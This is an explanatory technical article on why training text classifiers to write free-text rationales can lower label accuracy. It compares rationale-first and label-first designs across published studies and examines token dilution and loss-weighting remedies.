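# Why training a classifier to write rationales can lower its label accuracy, and what restores it

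## How a classifier is trained to produce a label and a rationale

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters and moderation systems that classify posts by whether they break a platform's rules. Researchers also train classifiers to write a rationale, a free-text statement of why an input deserves its label. The rationale gives a human reviewer something to check, but training a model to write it also changes what the model learns. In some studies, the labels are less accurate than those of the same model trained on labels alone, while other studies find no change or a gain.

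A moderation model for a platform that forbids threats of violence might receive this post: "Everyone bring a bat on Friday. We're going to teach them a lesson." The model must label the post "violating" or "allowed" and write a one-sentence rationale for the reviewer. If the post is a threat, the model should label it "violating" and explain that the writer urges a group to bring weapons and promises to hurt someone. If the account belongs to a baseball club, the model should label the post "allowed" and explain that it is banter before a game. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar set-up. Its prompt contains an instruction, the policy, the content and details of the account, and the model returns a label, a probability for that label and its reasoning.

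### Fine-tuning and cross-entropy

Most such classifiers start as pretrained language models. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of entries. Given the tokens so far, it uses millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, to compute a probability for every possible next token. Pretraining sets the parameters by having the model predict the next token in large amounts of ordinary text, and fine-tuning then adjusts them on a smaller set of examples from one task.

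The adjustment needs a measure of error, called the loss. For language models this is nearly always cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Suppose the correct label is "violating". A model that gave it a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of 0.11, one that gave it 0.5 incurs 0.69, and one that gave it 0.1 incurs 2.30. The training procedure works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes that change and moves on to the next batch of examples. When the target has several tokens, their losses add up:

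L = − Σₜ log p(zₜ | x, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

Here x is the post and zₜ is the t-th token of the target. Lowering this sum raises the probability of the whole target text. During training, the model always conditions on the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else.

In label-only fine-tuning, the model is trained to produce only the label. There are two common ways to get a label from the network, and *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) uses both to judge whether a user's prompt to a chatbot is safe, a task much like moderation. The model can generate the label as a word, in which case cross-entropy is computed over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Or the engineer can add a classification head, a small new layer that turns the network's internal summary of the input into one score per class, so that cross-entropy is computed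 over only two classes.

### Ways of adding a rationale

Joint training, in which one model learns to produce both the label and the rationale, comes in several formats. The table compares them with the older approach of using two separate models.

| Design | Input | Training target | At test time | Can the written rationale change the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale-first | The post | Rationale, then label | The model writes the rationale and then the label | Yes |
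| Label-first | The post | Label, then rationale | The label comes out first, and generation can stop there | No |
| Separate prompts | The post with a "label" or a "rationale" prefix | Label for one prefix, rationale for the other | The label prompt works alone | No |
| Classification head beside a text decoder | The post | A class for the head, text for the decoder | The head gives a label before any text exists | No, for the head's label |
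| Pipeline of two models | The post for one model; the rationale, with or without the post, for the other | Rationale for one model, label for the other | One model writes the rationale and the other labels it | Yes |

Rationale-first and label-first have different names in different papers. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) uses "Reason" and "Explain". The survey *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses "pre-thinking" and "post-thinking", and the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) uses "explain-then-predict" and "predict-then-explain".

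A label-first target is usually one string, with the label followed by the rationale. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) puts the word "explanation:" between them, so in this format the moderation model would learn to write "violating explanation: The post urges a group to bring weapons…". Adding a rationale makes the target much longer. In experiments by Alderete and colleagues, the loss was computed on two tokens when the model generated only a verdict, and on an average of 37 when it also generated a one-sentence reason.

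Separate-prompt training splits that string in two. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) put a label prefix or a rationale prefix in front of the same input and trained one model on both tasks, with the loss

L = L_label + λ · L_rationale

The loss weight λ sets how much the rationale counts relative to the label in training. After training, the operator can drop the rationale prompt and run the model as a plain classifier. If the operator keeps it, the reviewer may see a rationale that contradicts the label, because the model produces the two in separate runs. For example, the model may label the post "violating" and then, when prompted for a rationale, describe harmless banter. Chen and colleagues list this mismatch as the main weakness of the design.

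Classifiers have paired a classification head with a text decoder since at least *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018). The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One network encoded both sentences, a head predicted the relation, and a decoder wrote the rationale with the label as its first word. That word was the correct label during training and the head's prediction at test time. The loss was a weighted sum of the label loss, with weight α, and the rationale loss, with weight 1 − α.

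In *CLSGen* (Yoon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the classification head reads the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, before any rationale exists, while the text decoder learns to write a rationale followed by a label in words. The system therefore produces two labels for each input, which can differ, and the researchers measure how often they agree. Anyone quoting an accuracy for such a model has to specify which label it refers to.

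A pipeline trains the two models separately, so the label model can't correct the rationale model. Camburu and colleagues gave their label model only the rationale, and they noted the difficulty themselves, which is that a rationale alone may not determine the label. "A woman is a person" supports one label if the sentence under test is that a person is in the park, and the opposite label if it is that nobody is there. Likewise, "the post mentions a bat" isn't enough to label our post. Other pipelines also give the label model the original input, which removes that problem but allows the model to ignore the rationale.

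### Two factorisations of the same probability

Write y for the label and r for the rationale. The probability of the two together splits in two ways, as Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, set out:

p(y, r | x) = p(y | x) · p(r | x, y)

p(y, r | x) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

The top line corresponds to label-first output. The label comes from p(y | x), which does not contain r, so the rationale written afterwards cannot change it. Rationales can affect the label only through training, by changing the parameters that compute p(y | x). The same holds for the label prompt in separate-prompt training and for a classification head that reads only the input. The bottom line corresponds to rationale-first output and to pipelines that pass the input along with the rationale. In these cases, the label depends on the rationale the model wrote.

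Both lines are exact, so one might expect the order not to matter. Summing over all possible rationales does give the same label probability either way:

p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

A rationale-first model, however, writes one rationale instead of summing over all of them. Suppose the moderation model gives the baseball reading of our post a probability of 0.55 and the threat reading 0.45. It would answer "violating" with probability 0.2 after the baseball rationale and 0.95 after the threat rationale. The total is 0.55 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.95, or about 0.54, so a label-first model with the same probabilities flags the post. A rationale-first model that writes the more likely rationale lets it through. The two orders disagree even though the probabilities are consistent. Real models also have other sources of error, such as exposure bias, which is the mismatch between the correct rationales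 a model conditions on in training and the ones it writes itself at test time.

The factorisations also determine which data a design can use. Platforms tend to have many posts with a label and few with a rationale. Jang and Lukasiewicz point out that if the label model and the rationale model are trained separately, the factor p(y | x) can be trained on every labelled post, whereas both factors on the bottom line need posts with rationales.

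*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) sorts four designs by whether the rationale depends on a label and, separately, whether it can influence one. One design writes a rationale for every possible label and gives them all to a classifier, which picks the best-supported label. For our post, it would write one rationale for "violating" and one for "allowed" before deciding. Each rationale depends on the label it supports, but it can still influence the classifier's choice.

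A rationale may influence the label without accurately explaining it, though. Sun warns that even a readable, persuasive rationale may misrepresent how the model reached its decision.

### Where the rationales come from

Human annotators wrote the early collections of rationales. For e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues showed about 6,300 crowd workers sentence pairs with their correct labels. The workers first highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote a rationale using at least half of them. The researchers sent back about 11% of the rationales because they followed an empty template such as "Just because [one sentence] doesn't mean [the other]." A manual check of 1,000 items from the final set still found an error rate near 10%.

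In most recent work, a larger model writes the rationales, often after being shown the correct label. Shi and colleagues built a collection of 252,507 rationales this way, using rules and manual revision to catch bad ones. Their annotators gave higher quality scores to rationales written by a model that had seen the label. The risk is that the rationale merely restates the label. Alderete and colleagues therefore instructed an 8-billion-parameter model to name what each prompt was requesting, then checked 50 of its sentences and found none that would fit another prompt with the same label equally well. In *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025), the writing model also received the answer, but was instructed to keep "yes", "no" and their synonyms out of the rationale.

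The alternative is to withhold the correct label and filter the model's answers. Yoon and colleagues had a model label each input and justify its choice, up to a fixed number of times, and kept the first rationale that came with the correct label. If every attempt failed, they left the input out of the training set. The excluded inputs are probably harder, so a label-only model trained on the full set would learn from different data.

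Many papers also use "rationale" for highlighted input words. A highlight gives each input token a score or a yes-or-no mark, so it cannot add anything that the input lacks. A free-text rationale is not limited in content, style or length, as Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) note in *FRAME*. Highlighting "bat" and "teach them a lesson" shows the reviewer where to look, but doesn't explain why the words amount to a threat rather than sport. Wiegreffe and colleagues prefer free text for tasks that require background knowledge because highlights leave out this explanation.

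### What a fair comparison needs

The baseline for judging whether rationales lower accuracy is label-only fine-tuning, which trains the same base model on the same inputs with labels as the only target. For example, *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) compares a model trained on rationales and labels with one trained on labels alone, using the same hyper-parameters (the settings an engineer fixes before training) for both.

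Using identical settings for both formats may still favor one of them, because the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, may suit a one-word target but not a paragraph, or the reverse. Alderete and colleagues saw this problem when they compared two ways of updating a model's weights. One method led by two percentage points, but the lead vanished after they ran the same learning-rate search for both. Their model could also read 256 tokens of the prompt with a head but only 128 with generated text, so they repeated the comparison between formats on prompts short enough for both.

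Accuracy also depends on the random seed, which sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights. In Alderete and colleagues' generated-label models, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was 1.3 to 2.0 points, so a one-point gap between two single runs could easily be due to chance. They used up to 15 seeds per design, while three is more common in this literature.

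Accuracy is the share of inputs that receive the correct label. A generated answer that matches no label normally counts as wrong. Accuracy is misleading when one class is rare, as violations usually are. If 73 of 1,000 posts break the rules, a model that answers "allowed" every time is 92.7% accurate but finds none of the violations.

Macro-F1 is low when a model does badly on a rare class, even if its accuracy is high. For each class, precision is the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's members that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the classes and counts each class equally, however rare. The model that labels every post "allowed" has an F1 of 0.96 on allowed posts and 0 on violating ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.48. A model that flags 80 posts,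 50 of them correctly, has an accuracy of 94.7%, only two points higher, but a macro-F1 of 0.81.

The choice of metric also matters during training, because researchers save several versions of a model and keep the one that does best on held-out validation data. A version with a low combined loss may simply be good at writing rationales. *Reason2Decide* (2025) selects by macro-F1, and for its comparison with *Distilling Step-by-Step!* it tests the older method using both macro-F1 and the original selection rule, validation loss.

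## How much label accuracy changes in direct comparisons

In the earliest of these comparisons, from 2018, accuracy held steady when the label came from the input alone and fell when it came from a rationale the model had written. Later work has mostly repeated both results. Camburu and colleagues trained a recurrent network, of the kind common before pretrained language models, on SNLI, a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference. Trained on labels alone, the network averaged 84.01% accuracy on the test set over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points. When the network also had a decoder that learned to write rationales, separate from the classification head, it averaged 83.96%, with a standard deviation of 0.26. The difference of 0.05 points is about a fifth of the standard deviation between seeds.

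Camburu and colleagues reached 83.96% with joint training after trying nine loss weights and four decoder sizes and keeping the combination with the best label accuracy on validation data. An untuned loss weight might have done worse. In a hand check of 100 test pairs, only about 35% of the rationales that came with a correct label were themselves correct.

The pipeline in which the label model read only the written rationale scored 81.59%. It scored 81.71% when the rationale writer had an attention mechanism, which lets a decoder look back at individual words of the input. Both losses are more than five times the larger standard deviation, so chance is not a plausible cause. Attention raised the share of correct rationales from 50% to 64%, but it raised label accuracy by only 0.12 points.

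The same label model reached 96.83% when it read human rationales instead. The annotators had seen the correct label, and Hase and colleagues later estimated that about 97% of the human rationales in e-SNLI reveal it. The 96.83% therefore mostly measures how well a model can recover a label that the rationale already contains, rather than the accuracy that better rationale writing could achieve.

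*e-SNLI-VE* (Do, Camburu and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with a photograph in place of the first sentence and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. The label-only network scored 72.52%, the version with a rationale decoder 73.0%, and the pipeline 69.40%. (One sentence in the paper attributes the 69.40% to the decoder version but describes the pipeline's training.) The paper doesn't report how much scores vary between seeds. As a rough substitute, the label-only network scored 73.18% and 72.52% in two runs that differed only in the validation labels used to pick the checkpoint. That difference is larger than the half-point gain from rationales and much smaller than the three-point loss in the pipeline.

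### Gains, mostly over weak baselines

Some studies report that rationales raise accuracy. In *e-ViL*, Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021) trained three image-and-text models with and without rationales on up to three tasks each, making seven comparisons. Accuracy with rationales was equal or higher in six and fell from 69.7% to 69.2% in the other. Four of the gains were half a point or less, which is too small to interpret without repeated runs.

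The other two gains were 2.3 and 13.2 points, both with the same model. The larger gain was on common-sense questions about film scenes, where accuracy rose from 35.7% to 48.9%. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the strongest model in the benchmark reached 69.3% without rationales. The label-only version had evidently learned little of the task. Rationales may have supplied a training signal it lacked, but a better label-only training run might have too.

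In *INTERACTION*, Yu, Cristea and colleagues (2022) trained a small six-layer Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, on e-SNLI with three seeds. Label-only training gave 78.98% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 1.44. Training the network to write rationales as well, while still predicting the label from the input, gave 83.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.31. The gain of 4.4 points is about three times the larger standard deviation, so it is probably real. But the result is still below the 84.01% that the label-only recurrent network had reached on this test set in 2018. Yu and colleagues used one learning rate and ten epochs (passes through the training data) throughout, so here too the label-only model may have needed different settings.

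Two other versions let the written rationale influence the label. The one that used both the input and the rationale scored 79.85%, within one standard deviation of the baseline. The one that used only the rationale scored 73.73%, more than five points below the baseline.

The best-controlled gain comes from a recent study by Alderete and colleagues. They trained a 400-million-parameter model to judge whether prompts are safe, using LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added beside them. Writing a one-sentence reason after the verdict raised balanced accuracy by 4.0 points over a label-only model (nine seeds with reasons, 15 without). A content-free sentence of the same length did not improve accuracy, so the longer target alone can't explain the gain.

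Even here the baseline had room to improve, so some of the four points might have been available without rationales. Alderete and colleagues ran their learning-rate search only on a sister model that classifies, not on the model that writes reasons. In the sister model, the search erased LoRA's deficit against full fine-tuning, which updates every weight.

### Conflicting results with the same model

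Three studies used T5, a pretrained Google model that treats every task as turning one text into another. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained T5 to write the label and then the rationale, but they did not train a matched model to write only the label. Their nearest comparison is on a reading task, where the 11-billion-parameter version scored 86.6 on an F1 measure, against a published 87.6 for the same model without rationales. The rationales on that task were passages copied from the input, so the one-point gap is weak evidence about rationales written in free text.

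In another, more informative experiment, they kept all the labels but cut the number of rationales in the training data to about 100. Accuracy stayed roughly constant on e-SNLI and on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. If writing rationales had substantially lowered the model's accuracy, removing nearly all of them should have restored some of it.

Hase et al. and Wiegreffe et al. both ran label-only baselines with T5-Base, which has 220 million parameters. On SNLI, both found that adding rationales changed label accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. With the full training set, Hase et al. measured 91.01% for labels alone and 91.14% and 91.20% for two versions of separate-prompt training. Wiegreffe et al. measured 90.95% for labels alone and 90.81% for label-first.

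The results on CommonsenseQA differ, although both comparisons used the same version of the questions and had similar baselines, 68.84% and 69.16%. Training with separate prompts for the label and the rationale left accuracy nearly unchanged, at 69.26% or 68.95% depending on whether the rationale prompt contained the label. Training on a single string with the label before the rationale lowered accuracy to 64.84%.

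Several differences in procedure could explain this. Hase and colleagues tuned the loss weight for label accuracy, trained each model with five seeds and kept the best. They also scored each answer option and took the most likely one, so the model could not produce an invalid answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues had the model generate its answer freely and stopped training when the validation loss no longer fell. In joint training, that loss includes the loss on the rationale.

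Both results are also uncertain because the validation set has only 950 questions, which gives each accuracy a 95% confidence interval of about three points either way. Hase and colleagues found no statistically significant change in any of their four T5 designs, but with so few questions they could easily have missed a loss of two points. The 4.3-point loss in the other study is close to the limit of what sampling error could produce.

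Wiegreffe and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy, from 61.75% to 55.61%, on a later version of the dataset with 1,221 validation questions. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this drop, but the training rationales were bad. Hase and colleagues report that about 20% of them came from a small set of repeated rationales unrelated to the question. Narang and colleagues found one example that asks what a girl thinks boys have. Its answer is "cooties" and its rationale is "american horror comedy film directed".

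In both studies, using a written rationale to choose the label tended to lower label accuracy. Accuracy fell to 53.47% on the first version of CommonsenseQA in Wiegreffe and colleagues' pipeline, whose label model never saw the question. Hase and colleagues' label model also read the question, and their pipeline lost only 2.1 points, which was not significant. When they rebuilt it with GPT-2 to write the rationales and BERT to classify, SNLI accuracy fell from 87.01% to 85.67%. That 1.3-point drop is more than sampling error would easily produce on a test set of nearly 10,000 pairs, although Hase and colleagues describe these results as showing no difference.

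### Results with newer language models

Recent models can often classify text without fine-tuning, and rationales may help them before fine-tuning but hurt them afterwards. *Extreme Speech Classification in the Era of LLMs* (Mahajan and Rangaswamy, 2025) tested models on sorting Indian examples of extreme speech into derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous. Before fine-tuning, the models classified better when they wrote a rationale before the label. After fine-tuning, models trained on rationales and labels did worse than those trained on labels alone. Mahajan and Rangaswamy suggest this is because the combined loss on rationales and labels does not directly optimise classification accuracy. They give no figures for the comparison, so the size of the effect is unclear.

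Shi and colleagues tested a 0.5-billion-parameter model on five Chinese-language tasks, including topic classification and detecting a writer's stance. Fine-tuning on labels alone averaged 73.39, compared with 68.09 when the model wrote the label before the rationale and 61.25 when it wrote the rationale first. Each score is a mean over three seeds, with no spread reported, but both formats with rationales scored below label-only fine-tuning on all five tasks, which is unlikely to be chance. A design that computed the label loss and the rationale loss separately gained 3.6 points over the baseline, so the same rationales could raise or lower scores depending on how they were used in training.

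The drop in scores was smaller with a larger model, but it did not disappear. At 7 billion parameters, the label-only scores average 88.51 and the rationale-first scores 80.02. The losses varied widely by task, with about three points lost on topic classification but 21 on reading comprehension that requires common sense. This fits poorly with the intuition that rationales should help most on tasks that need reasoning.

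The largest set of runs comes from *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned models to predict from health records whether a person would develop dementia within five years. Performance was measured by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who develops dementia above a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Across 504 configurations, the mean ROC-AUC was 0.734 for label-only training, 0.604 for rationale-first training with free-form rationales, and 0.592 for rationale-first training with step-by-step rationales.

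The count of 504 makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because it includes seven ways of generating output from each of 72 trained models. Averages over a grid also include settings that nobody would choose. But the gap remains when only the best configurations are compared, with label-only reaching 0.849 and rationale-first 0.698. In a separate comparison on two 7- to 8-billion-parameter models, the drop was smaller, from 0.782 to 0.738 and from 0.771 to 0.676. Label-first training on the same rationales scored 0.814 and 0.788. With 853 people in the test set, those small gains over label-only training could be due to chance, and Su and colleagues claim only that label-first matches it.

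A clinical expert rated a sample of Su and colleagues' rationales highly for accuracy and for sticking to the patient's record. When Su and colleagues added five worked examples with rationales to the prompts of models they had not fine-tuned, mean ROC-AUC rose from 0.552 to 0.648. They take this as a sign that the rationales carry useful information, but they did not test the same five examples without rationales, so the examples themselves may have caused the improvement.

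### How the change varies with design, task and model

The table gives the main comparisons, grouped by whether the written rationale can affect the label. Scores are percentages, except for the dementia task.

| Design | Study | Model | Task | Label-only | With rationales | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Label does not depend on the written rationale** | | | | | | |
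| Head beside decoder | Camburu and colleagues | Recurrent network | SNLI | 84.01 | 83.96 | 0.25 and 0.26 |
| Head beside decoder | Do and colleagues | Image-text network | Image and sentence | 72.52 | 73.0 | Not given |
| Head beside decoder | Kayser and colleagues | e-UG (their strongest) | Film-scene questions | 69.3 | 69.8 | Not given |
| Head beside decoder | Kayser and colleagues | FME (an older model) | Film-scene questions | 35.7 | 48.9 | Not given |
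| Head beside decoder | Yu and colleagues | Small Transformer | SNLI | 78.98 | 83.42 | 1.44 and 0.31 |
| Separate prompts | Hase and colleagues | T5-Base | CommonsenseQA | 68.84 | 69.26 | Not given (best of five) |
| Label-first | Wiegreffe and colleagues | T5-Base | SNLI | 90.95 | 90.81 | Not given |
| Label-first | Wiegreffe and colleagues | T5-Base | CommonsenseQA | 69.16 | 64.84 | Not given |
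| Label-first | Shi and colleagues | Qwen1.5, 0.5B | Five Chinese tasks | 73.39 | 68.09 | Not given |
| Label-first | Su and colleagues | Qwen3, 8B | Dementia (ROC-AUC) | 0.771 | 0.788 | Not given |
| **Label depends on the written rationale** | | | | | | |
| Pipeline, rationale only | Camburu and colleagues | Recurrent network | SNLI | 84.01 | 81.71 | 0.25 and 0.36 |
| Pipeline, rationale only | Do and colleagues | Image-text network | Image and sentence | 72.52 | 69.40 | Not given |
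| Pipeline, input and rationale | Hase and colleagues | T5-Base | CommonsenseQA | 68.84 | 66.74 | Not given (best of five) |
| One system, input and rationale | Yu and colleagues | Small Transformer | SNLI | 78.98 | 79.85 | 1.44 and 0.35 |
| Rationale-first | Shi and colleagues | Qwen1.5, 0.5B | Five Chinese tasks | 73.39 | 61.25 | Not given |
| Rationale-first | Shi and colleagues | Qwen1.5, 7B | Five Chinese tasks | 88.51 | 80.02 | Not given |
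| Rationale-first | Su and colleagues | Qwen3, 8B | Dementia (ROC-AUC) | 0.771 | 0.676 | Not given |

Whether the label depends on the written rationale predicts the change in accuracy better than anything else in the table. When it does, accuracy usually falls, by two or three points in the older pipelines and by eight to twelve in Shi and colleagues' averages. The only increase among these designs is smaller than the spread between seeds. When the label does not depend on the rationale, half of the changes are half a point or less, and the larger ones include both gains and losses.

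The task matters too, but its effect is harder to isolate. Label-first training did not lower T5-Base's accuracy on SNLI, which has about 549,000 training pairs and three fixed labels. It lowered the same model's accuracy by four points on CommonsenseQA, which has 7,610 training questions, each with its own answer options. A small dataset may have too few labels for the model to learn from while it also learns to write rationales. However, Alderete and colleagues saw a gain with 29,000 prompts, and Su and colleagues saw no loss with at most about 15,000 records.

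Evidence from one model family suggests that larger models lose less label accuracy. Using a model built for reasoning does not prevent the loss. In Su and colleagues' experiments, the reasoning-oriented Qwen3 lost about twice as much accuracy from rationale-first training as the older Qwen2.5.

Differences in how the loss was weighted may explain many of the remaining disagreements. Camburu, Do, Hase and their colleagues all chose the loss weight that gave the best label accuracy, and none of them found a significant drop in accuracy when the model predicted the label from the input alone. Wiegreffe and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues in their label-first runs, trained on the label and rationale as one string with every token weighted equally, and both found drops of four to six points. Alderete and colleagues and Su and colleagues also used one string but found no drop, so an untuned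 loss does not always lower accuracy.

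## How rationale tokens outweigh the label in the training loss

When the label and the rationale form one target string, the usual loss counts every token equally, and nearly all of the tokens belong to the rationale. Suppose our moderation model writes its label as one token, followed by a rationale of 60 tokens. Partway through training, the label token has a loss of 0.4, meaning that the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.67. The rationale tokens have an average loss of 1.2. The total is

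0.4 + 60 × 1.2 = 72.4

The label is 1 of 61 tokens and contributes 0.4 of the total loss of 72.4, or 0.55%. Many training programs divide the total by the number of tokens, but this shrinks both parts equally, so their shares stay the same. The label's share falls as the rationale gets longer, an effect called token dilution.

Some programs average the loss over each example's tokens before averaging over examples. A label with a 120-token rationale then gets about half the weight of a label with a 60-token one. If annotators write more about difficult posts, the labels of those posts get the least weight.

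Rationale tokens can dilute the label's share of the loss without lowering accuracy. A model with enough capacity and training time could fit both targets, and the label's small share would only slow training. In Alderete and colleagues' experiments, the verdict label took up 2 of about 37 tokens, and the model still became more accurate when trained with reasons. Dilution should do more harm when training is short or when the two tasks compete for the same parameters.

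### Why a share of the loss is not a share of the gradient

Training updates the parameters using the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter. A target with a large loss does not always have a large gradient. The network computes a score for every possible token and converts the scores to probabilities. With cross-entropy, if the correct token has probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to its score is p − 1. In our example, this slope is −0.33 for the label and −0.70 for a rationale token with a loss of 1.2, so the rationale token has three times the label's loss but only about twice its slope.

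The label's share of the gradient also depends on the directions in which the tokens push the parameters. If all 60 rationale tokens pushed the same way, their slopes would add up to 42, and the label would supply 0.8% of the combined push. If they pushed in unrelated directions, they would partly cancel, so their total would grow with the square root of the number of tokens, to about 5.4, and the label would supply about 6%. These figures are only illustrative, because the gradient on a parameter also depends on the network's internal state at each token.

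Part of the rationale loss can remain even when the model can't learn anything more from it. Suppose half of the training rationales start with "The" and half with "This", and nothing in the post predicts which. The model does best by giving each word a probability of 0.5, which results in a loss of 0.69 on that word every time. From then on, updates toward "The" and updates toward "This" cancel out on average. Free text contains many such choices of wording, so the rationale can still make up 99% of the loss when the model has little left to learn from it.

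The leftover updates from the rationale add noise. Adam, the most common training algorithm, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so this noise can shrink the steps that improve label accuracy.

### Rules for weighting the label and the rationale

The obvious remedy is to give the label more weight, as the e-SNLI loss can with its weights α and 1 − α. If both losses are sums over tokens, they contribute equally when

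α × 0.4 = (1 − α) × 72, so α = 72 / 72.4 ≈ 0.994

A search over weights from 0.1 to 0.9 would not get close to this balance, because even α = 0.9 gives the label only 4.8% of the loss.

*Distilling Step-by-Step!* puts a weight λ on the rationale loss alone. With λ = (1 − α) / α, this rule differs only in overall scale, and the contributions in our example are equal at λ ≈ 0.0056. Both calculations change if the program first averages each loss over its own tokens. The rationale loss is then 1.2 instead of 72, and the label contributes 25% of the total at λ = 1. A published loss weight is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also specifies whether the losses are sums or averages.

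Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, build the averaging into the rule:

L = α · (mean loss on label tokens) + (1 − α) · (mean loss on rationale tokens)

With α = 0.5, the loss in our example is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.8. The label contributes 0.2 of that, or 25%. Its token now has 60 times the weight of a rationale token, and a longer rationale would not reduce the label's share. That share is below 50% only because the label has the lower average loss. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (Ghita and Desai, 2026) applies the same rule within each training example and then averages over examples.

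Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, use a more general version that allows any number of groups. They sort the tokens of a target by role, such as answer, citation and connecting prose, and give each group a share of the total weight proportional to nᵃ, where n is the number of tokens in the group and a is an exponent the engineer sets. The weights are equal across tokens when a = 1 and across groups when a = 0. With only two groups, the label and the rationale, a = 0 is the same as the region averages above with α = 0.5.

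The weights can also be learned during training. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, do this for a guardrail, a filter that checks prompts before they reach a chatbot. It labels each prompt safe or unsafe and marks the words that justify the label. It writes no text, so it is only indirect evidence about rationales. Leaving aside some extra terms inside each task's loss, the rule is

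L = L₁ / (2σ₁²) + L₂ / (2σ₂²) + log σ₁ + log σ₂

Here L₁ is the label loss, L₂ is the loss on the word marks, and the model learns σ₁ and σ₂ along with its other parameters. The method is called uncertainty weighting because σ represents the noise in a task. A larger σ lowers the weight of its task, and the logarithms keep σ from growing without limit. For given losses, the total is lowest when σ₁² = L₁ and σ₂² = L₂. Each weighted loss then equals ½, so the two tasks contribute equally to the total whether their losses are sums or averages.

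A task's weight, 1/(2L), rises as its loss, L, falls. If the label loss fell to 0.01, its weight would reach 50, while a rationale loss that levelled off at 1 would have a weight of 0.5. Late in training, the model might therefore overfit the labels, fitting the training examples more closely without improving on new posts.

The table applies each rule to the example of one label token and 60 rationale tokens.

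| Rule | Setting | Label's share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Every token equal | None | 0.55% |
| Convex weight on summed losses | α = 0.9 | 4.8% |
| Added rationale term, summed losses | λ = 0.1 | 5.3% |
| Region averages | α = 0.5 | 25% |
| Token groups | a = 0.5 | 4.1% |
| Token groups | a = 0 | 25% |
| Learned uncertainty weights | σ² equal to each loss | 50% |

### What reweighting gained

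Heimann and Jacob provide the clearest comparison with uniform weighting. They fine-tuned models on 1,176 questions about American housing law. Each target was a yes or no followed by a citation of the relevant statute, which takes the place of the rationale in a label-first target. The yes or no made up 5.1% of the tokens and the citation 81.4%.

They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a jurisdiction where the answer is yes above one where the answer is no. The scores below are means over three seeds.

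| Training | Qwen3.5-9B, jurisdictions in training | Llama 3.1-8B, jurisdictions in training | Qwen3.5-9B, new jurisdictions | Llama 3.1-8B, new jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token equal | 0.652 | 0.630 | 0.576 | 0.595 |
| Every group equal | 0.760 | 0.748 | 0.603 | 0.611 |
| Answer only | 0.768 | 0.727 | 0.578 | 0.608 |

On jurisdictions in the training data, models trained on the answer and citation with uniform weights scored about 0.10 to 0.12 lower than models trained on the answer alone. Giving every group equal weight closed nearly all of this gap for Qwen and raised Llama's score above that of answer-only training. The equal-weight Qwen model picked the right citation from ten options 98% of the time, compared with 38% for the model trained on answers alone.

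However, these scores mostly measure how well the models memorized facts from their training data. A moderation model has to label posts it has never seen, so scores on the new jurisdictions are a better guide. On those, equal group weights gained only 0.02 to 0.03 over uniform weights, while the standard deviation of the uniform runs was 0.015 to 0.021. Adding citations to the target had also done little or no harm on new jurisdictions.

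A control experiment supports the idea that the gain came from the answer's weight. When Heimann and Jacob gave equal weight to randomly placed groups with the same lengths as the real ones, they recovered only 9% of the gain on Qwen. When the group lengths were also random, the model did slightly worse than with uniform weighting.

Upweighting the answer did not help on school mathematics problems. The answer again made up 5.1% of the tokens, but it came after a worked solution. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 68.4% with uniform weights and 67.4% with equal group weights, a difference that was not significant over five seeds. When the answer got about four-fifths of the weight, accuracy fell to 64.8%.

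The order of the output probably explains the different results. A mistake in the worked solution leads to a wrong answer, even if the model has learned to write the final number well. Rationale-first classifiers have the same problem. Once the model has written that a post urges a group to bring weapons, the label "violating" is easy to predict. The model makes the difficult decision earlier, in the rationale tokens, and upweighting the label reduces the weight on those tokens.

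Token dilution therefore explains the drops in accuracy from label-first training better than the larger drops from rationale-first training. Shi and colleagues' label-first model lost accuracy when trained with one loss over the whole string, but their design with separate losses gained accuracy. This fits dilution, although separating the losses may have changed more than their weights.

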